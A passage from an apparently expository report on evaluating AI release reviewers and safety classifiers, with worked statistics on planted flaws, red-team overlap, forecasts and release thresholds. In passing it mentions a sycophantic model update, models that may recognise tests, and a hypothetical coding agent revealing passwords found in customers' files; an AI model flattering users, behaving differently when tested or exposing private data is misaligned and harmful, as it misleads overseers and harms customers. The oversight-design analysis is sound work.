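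Executives, like voters, can give more credit for fixing a harm than for preventing one. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, the whole company could see who had fixed it. If the testers' unease had stopped the update, hardly anyone would have noticed. After each review, the organization can circulate a short note on the faults that reviewers found and developers fixed before launch. This gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate minor faults, so someone outside the team should reproduce a few of the reported faults.

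### Speed targets and payment per finding

Security teams often measure how quickly analysts deal with alerts. Suppose an analyst gets 60 alerts in a shift, of which 58 are harmless and take five minutes each, and two are real attacks that take two hours each to investigate. An analyst who investigates properly averages 8.8 minutes per alert, while one who closes the real attacks after five minutes each averages five. If the target is six minutes, only the second analyst meets it.

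Security teams rarely publish records that would show how often this happens, so the drug studies are the closest good evidence. But the incentive is clear, and an intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks while the analyst earns praise for fast work.

The remedy is to measure accuracy as well as speed. A second analyst can reinvestigate a random 5% of closed alerts without knowing how the first one decided. If the first analyst wrongly closes two alerts per shift, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them within 20 shifts. This check adds three alerts' worth of work per shift. The team could instead apply the speed target only to the first look at each alert, but analysts could then meet it by passing everything on to a colleague.

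**Paying a red team for each finding** encourages it to look for flaws that are easy to find. If a company pays $2,000 per finding and a tester can find five minor flaws a week, the tester earns $40,000 in four weeks. Suppose the tester could instead spend those four weeks looking for one severe flaw, with a 25% chance of finding it. The company would have to pay $160,000 for the severe flaw for the search to pay as well on average.

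Payment per finding also attracts reports of flaws that don't exist. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offered outsiders cash for each security flaw they found. They ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Each false report took almost no effort to send, but a volunteer had to spend time checking it.

A company can pay more for severe flaws and nothing for flaws that others can't reproduce. This will lead to more disputes about severity, since much more money depends on it. Alternatively, the company can pay the red team for its time, whatever the team finds. That removes the reason to prefer easy flaws, but also much of the reason to work hard, so the company should occasionally plant a flaw to check that the team is still looking.

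The more careful measures can also mislead once reviewers adapt to them:

| Measure | How to score well without reviewing better | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Forecast only harms with well-known rates | Let someone else choose half of the harms | Reviewers spend time on harms they think unimportant |
| Planted flaws found | Search for the kinds of flaw that testers like to plant | Change who invents the flaws | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
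| Agreement with a second panel | Guess what the other panel will say | Give credit for real problems that the other panel missed | Panels may exaggerate small problems |
| Quality of the review file | Write more and test less | Have the inspector rerun some tests | Computing time and a stored copy of the model |
| Overruled warnings that came true | Warn about everything | Require a probability with each warning | It takes many cases to judge the probabilities |

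### Reviewers and evaluators who depend on the developer

Some pressures come from whoever pays the reviewer. A reviewer who owns $2 million of the company's stock loses $40,000 if a hold lowers the price by 2%. The company can pay its reviewers a fixed salary and have them sell their shares, or at least not tie their bonuses to launches. It may then have trouble recruiting people whom other teams offer stock. Having reviewers sell their shares also removes one reason for them to be careful, because shareholders lose money too when a release goes badly wrong.

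A reviewer's promotion matters as much as pay. If the head of product decides who gets promoted, reviewers will hesitate to delay that person's launches. Somebody outside the product line should therefore judge reviewers. But this person will know less about the product and won't suffer from delays, so reviewers may now feel pressure to block launches needlessly. That is another reason to write down in advance what would be lost by holding a launch, and to judge reviewers against it.

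Outside evaluators have the same problem when the developer chooses them, pays them and decides what they can see. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract, so even an honest one may soften the findings when a case is close.

The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. Under this system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted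 less.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. But they changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the common fund would have achieved without the rechecks. Pollution is also easier to check than a judgment that a model is safe enough to release.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could copy the Gujarat system by collecting fees from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself. But if the same few companies control its budget, evaluators will still depend on them as a group. A common fund also makes it harder to match each model with the evaluators who know most about it.

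OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If the law guaranteed their access, a developer could not end it because of an unwelcome report. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may still come to share the staff's views. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, but they would leave when they had just learned how the company works.

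Elon Musk has proposed that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals don't need each other's fees, and they would be eager to find faults. They might also invent faults, or agree to review each other leniently because each would be reviewed in turn. Outsiders would have to reproduce the serious findings, and developers would have to show their newest models to their competitors.

An organization can look for signs of dependence in its own contracts. Suppose a developer has hired outside evaluators 16 times. It hired them again after seven of the eight favorable reports but only two of the eight critical ones. If the verdicts made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The critical evaluators may have done worse work, so somebody should read the reports before drawing a conclusion. But other evaluators will notice the pattern, and it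 will affect what they write.

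## Putting the measures together in a yearly assessment

After collecting these measures for a year, an organization has to decide how much weight to give each one. The weights depend mainly on how many decisions its reviewers make and how soon anyone learns the outcomes. AI developers differ on both points from the drug regulators and security teams whose methods they might copy.

### Three fields compared

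| | Drug regulation | Security operations | Release of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 65 on new drugs at the FDA in 2025 | From about 36,000 alerts to tens of millions per organization | 16 releases at Anthropic in the 12 months to November 2026 |
| Speed of outcomes | A median of 4.2 years to a drug's first safety event | Often the same day, but a median of 122 days for espionage | Days for faults that every user sees, up to 54 days for the Medicare breach |
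| Visibility of outcomes | Side effects can look like the disease | Logs show many attacks, but not all | Good on the company's own servers, poor elsewhere |
| Adversary | No | Yes | Yes, and models may also recognize tests |
| May blocked cases be sampled? | No | Yes, if the risk is low | Not dangerous models, but low-risk requests can be |
| Can an approval be recalled? | Yes, but patients have already taken the drug | Analysts can reopen an alert, but not get stolen data back | Within hours on the company's servers, never once the weights are out |

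The drug figure is the sum of 46 approvals and 19 refusal letters in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The FDA approved 143 applications in fiscal year 2025, counting new versions of existing drugs. A refused drug can be approved within months. BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* describes how the FDA turned down Forzinity, a drug for the rare disease Barth syndrome, in May 2025 and approved it less than a month after the company reapplied in August.

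Counts of daily security alerts differ enormously between studies. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100. According to CIO Dive, a 2026 survey of 649 practitioners found an average of 4,330, of which teams investigated 37%, though a company that sells AI to security teams paid for the survey. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* reports between 24,000 and 134,000 a day at an American supercomputing center. Part of the difference probably comes from how many alerts software filters out before anyone counts them. Even at the lowest figure, a security team gets more cases in a day than an AI developer has releases in a year.

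The figure of 16 AI releases comes from *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* (2026), an LLM Reference page that tracks new models. Even a government body that tests many companies' models sees few of them. The UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

These releases also aren't independent. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its higher risk thresholds for autonomy and for chemical and biological weapons. The company then applied the same conclusion to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is less capable on most tests. If the judgment about Opus was wrong, the one about Sonnet may be wrong too, so 16 releases are weaker evidence about the reviewers than 16 unrelated cases would be.

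Security teams learn outcomes much faster than drug regulators do, but they still miss some. At the supercomputing center, analysts detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with the alert records, so a second analyst rechecking closed alerts would not have found those four.

Old tests also become less useful as adversaries get faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A team that did well on planted attacks from 2022 might be far too slow today. AI companies likewise need new planted flaws every year to test their safety reviewers.

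The estimate of recall time comes from the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer, published a request log showing that the model stopped working less than five hours after the government's order arrived.

### Measures for releases and measures for classifiers

A developer's release reviewers work with about as few cases as a drug regulator, while its misuse classifiers handle as many as a security team. The same company therefore needs two kinds of assessment:

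| Measure | A few large releases | High-volume classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Score common, milder harms; keep the rest for later years | Compare predicted and actual rates every month |
| Planted flaws | A few dozen, mostly in transcripts | Hundreds or thousands of known cases |
| Second opinion | As many decisions as the company can afford | A random sample |
| Let-through sample | No | Only for low-risk requests |
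| Inspection of files | Every decision | A random sample, plus the most serious cases |
| Overruled advice | Record every case | Record changes to the classifier's settings |

Anthropic reported that when it launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At a rate just below 5%, a service with a million sessions a day would flag almost 50,000 of them. If experts relabel a random 1,000 of these, they can estimate the share of needless blocks to within about three percentage points. Anthropic deletes Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, so a company with such a rule has to draw a sample every month instead of waiting until the end of the year.

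The assessment also has to compare the result with what the company intended. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger than in any previous launch. Many needless blocks may therefore result from the company's policy rather than from poor work by the people who built the classifiers.

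Known cases are easy to run in large numbers. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, 61 harmful coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, a hit rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This tested the model without its extra safeguards, but a company can test a classifier in the same way. If the model nearly always gave the same answer to the same request, the repeats added little information, and with only 61 harmful requests the hit rate for similar requests could be anywhere from 73% to 91%.

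### One company's year

Imagine a company that made 12 release decisions in a year. Its reviewers recommended releasing eight models and holding four. Executives overruled one of the holds, so the company released nine models and held three. One of the eight models the reviewers had cleared, a coding agent, then caused a serious incident by revealing passwords it had found in customers' files.

| Measure | Result | 95% range | What it bears on |
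|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with a serious incident | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0.3% to 48% | Skill, strictness and luck |
| Planted flaws found | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% | Skill and strictness |
| Clean cases flagged | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5% to 36% | Skill and strictness |
| Flaws in one model, estimated from two red teams | About 47, of which the teams found 33 | 33 to about 61 | The red teams' skill |
| Repeat reviews in disagreement | 2 of 6 (33%) | 10% to 70% | Consistency |
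| Recommended holds overruled | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.6% to 81% | The organization's use of advice |

(The rows with a single event use the exact binomial method, which is safer for such small counts. The other percentages use the Wilson method.)

The planted-flaw results are the best evidence of skill. The reviewers flagged 17 of the 40 cases, and 14 of those had flaws. Picking 17 cases at random would do this well only about once in 1,900 tests. The reviewers can clearly tell flawed cases from clean ones, though we don't know their hit rate precisely.

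The kinds of flaw the reviewers missed are more useful than the total. They found only three of the eight planted flaws that involved passwords or access to accounts, but 11 of the other 12. If the six misses had been spread at random, at least five would have fallen among the password and access flaws only about 2% of the time. The incident had already given a reason to check passwords, which matters because people who search any set of results for a weakness will usually find one.

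A 33% disagreement rate between repeat reviews is hard to interpret, because two panels that each recommended holding a random quarter of models would disagree on 37.5% of them, or two or three out of six. The reasons for the disagreements are more informative. One was a close call, with the first panel putting the risk at 1% and the second at 2%, on either side of the company's 1.5% threshold. In the other, the second panel noticed that the model could be tricked into revealing passwords, which the first panel had not tested. The first panel then raised its estimate from 1% to 5% and recommended a hold.

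**Red teams.** The two teams found 24 and 18 flaws in the same model, and nine were the same, so the simple estimate of the total is 48, as in the earlier example. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, gives

(24 + 1)(18 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1 = 46.5

About 14 flaws may remain, but the estimate ranges from none to about 28. The second team found nine flaws that the first had missed, which is a good reason to keep the second team. The results don't show which team is better. The first found 50% of the flaws that the second found, and the second found 38% of those that the first found, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

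Even the range of 33 to 61 may be too narrow. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the overlap between three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, and checked the results against the true number. When the simulated logs lost records independently, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one log could not record, the intervals contained it only 19% of the time, yet were barely wider. If some flaws are hard for both red teams to find, the company's estimate could be badly wrong without looking any less precise.

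**The incident.** The reviewers had estimated the chance of serious harm for every model:

| Recommendation and decision | Estimated chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Cleared and released | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% |
| Recommended for a hold, but released | 4% |
| Held | 2%, 5%, 12% |

The coding agent was one of the two models that the reviewers had given a 1% chance of a serious incident. If all eight forecasts for the cleared models were right, the chance of at least one serious incident among them was 3.6%. If the true risks were three times as high, that chance was 10.6%, also about three times as high. An executive who had thought there was a 20% chance that the reviewers underestimate risk threefold, and otherwise trusted their forecasts, should raise that to about 42% after the incident.

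That is a good reason to read the file and raise the forecasts for similar models. In August 2026, Anthropic similarly raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from very low to low. It did so because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

### How the verdict depends on the loss from a harmful release

Whether the reviewers were too strict or too lax depends on L, the loss from a harmful release. If a hold costs $30 million, the reviewers' own forecasts lead to very different verdicts:

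| Assumed loss (L) | Threshold for a hold | Recommended holds that were justified | Cleared models that should have waited | Overruling the fourth hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 15% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 | Right |
| $500 million | 6% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 8 | Right |
| $2 billion | 1.5% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | Wrong |
| $20 billion | 0.15% | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Wrong |

The sales department is right that the reviewers are too strict if L is $500 million, but the reviewers are far too lax if L is $20 billion. The executives who overruled the reviewers were right if L was below $750 million, because a 4% chance of losing $750 million is an expected loss of $30 million.

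If the reviewers underestimate risk threefold, they are too lax even at $2 billion. The two cleared models forecast at 1% would have had an actual risk of 3%, and the two forecast at 0.5% would have been right at the threshold. The company would then need to correct the forecasts and leave the threshold alone, because lowering the threshold as well would correct for the same error twice.

The value of better testing also depends on L. Suppose the second red team costs $2 million a year. If the loss L is $2 billion, the team pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a harmful release that year by a tenth of a percentage point. If L is $200 million, it has to reduce the chance by one percentage point.

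### Decisions the assessment can support

**Retraining** is the easiest to justify. The incident, the planted flaws and one of the repeat reviews all suggest that the reviewers are weak on passwords and access. None would be convincing alone, but they come from different sources. The company should train the reviewers on such flaws, or hire someone who already knows them, and then test the team on new examples. Training the reviewers to be more careful in general would do little good, since they found nearly all the other flaws.

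The company can also justify keeping a second team, because the second red team found nine additional flaws and the second review panel changed a verdict. Before paying for another year, the company should check how severe the flaws were, since nine trivial ones may not be worth $2 million.

To change the threshold, the executives need to agree on a range for L more than they need another year of data. If they settle on $2 billion to $20 billion, they should lower the threshold, and the reviewers should expect to recommend more holds. If the executives settle on $300 million, they should raise it to 10%. Either way, the reviewers weren't at fault for applying the 1.5% threshold the company gave them.

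Whether to **give the board more power** depends on why the executives overruled the reviewers. One case can't show that they usually ignore good advice. The model they released has done no serious harm so far, but there was a 96% chance of that if the reviewers' 4% forecast was right. One case can, however, reveal a faulty procedure. If the only reason on file is that the company had already announced the launch date, nobody weighed the risk against the cost of waiting, and the company could require the board's consent before anyone overrules a hold. If the executives instead wrote that L was about $500 million and explained why, the company should discuss that figure before it changes anyone's powers.

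### Decisions it can't support

The company shouldn't dismiss a reviewer over a single incident. If a reviewer clears nine models a year, each with a 1% chance of serious harm, which is below the threshold, the chance of at least one serious incident within five years is 36%. A company that dismissed people after one incident would regularly lose good reviewers, and the rest would learn to block everything.

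One unpopular hold is not a good reason either. If the forecasts for the three held models were exactly right, there was an 82% chance that none would have done serious harm. Assuming each serious harm would have caused a loss of $2 billion, the holds were still worth making, because they cost $90 million and prevented an expected loss of $380 million. The sales department may be right that a hold was probably needless, but that does not mean the reviewer made a mistake.

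The company also cannot rank individual reviewers on a year's results. With 20 planted flaws each, two equally good reviewers would differ by at least four about a quarter of the time, so finding 16 rather than 12 is only weak evidence of being the better reviewer. Three years of results would help. A reviewer who found 42 of 60 flaws would probably have a true hit rate between 57% and 80%. That range is still wide, but it is narrow enough to identify a reviewer who is doing very badly.

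Other evidence may justify dismissal. A reviewer who reported tests that never took place has been dishonest, and one such file is enough to dismiss them. A reviewer who keeps missing the same kind of flaw after training, in tests where colleagues find it, may be unsuited to the job.

### A minimum version for a small organization

A company with three releases a year and one reviewer can't run two red teams or fill a second panel. It can still do the following:

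1. **Write one page before each decision.** The reviewer names the main harms, gives a probability for each, recommends a release or a hold, and explains why. The executives add what a hold would cost and a range for L. Everyone signs and dates the page before the decision.

2. **Plant ten flaws a year.** Someone other than the reviewer adds them to test transcripts, along with ten clean cases, and keeps a sealed list. A small company that builds on another developer's model should concentrate on what it controls, such as the tools and files it lets the model use.

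3. **Ask an outsider to repeat the closest decision.** This could be a reviewer from another small company, who gets the same file but not the first verdict. The two companies can take turns, as long as they sign a confidentiality agreement and don't compete.

4. **Check what happened.** Six months after each release, someone who took no part in the review looks through the logs and complaints and settles the forecasts. They look again a year later for incidents that came to light in the meantime.

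5. **Record every overruled recommendation**, with the name of the person who overruled it and the reason.

A test with ten planted flaws will reveal only serious weaknesses in a reviewer. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 70% would find three or fewer only about 1% of the time, so that result is a good reason to retrain the reviewer or get help. A reviewer who finds six may be anywhere from poor to very good, so the company should combine the result with next year's.

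If the company has time for only one of these steps, it should choose the first. It can plant flaws or hire an outsider later, but once people know how a release turned out, they can no longer reliably say what they would have predicted.
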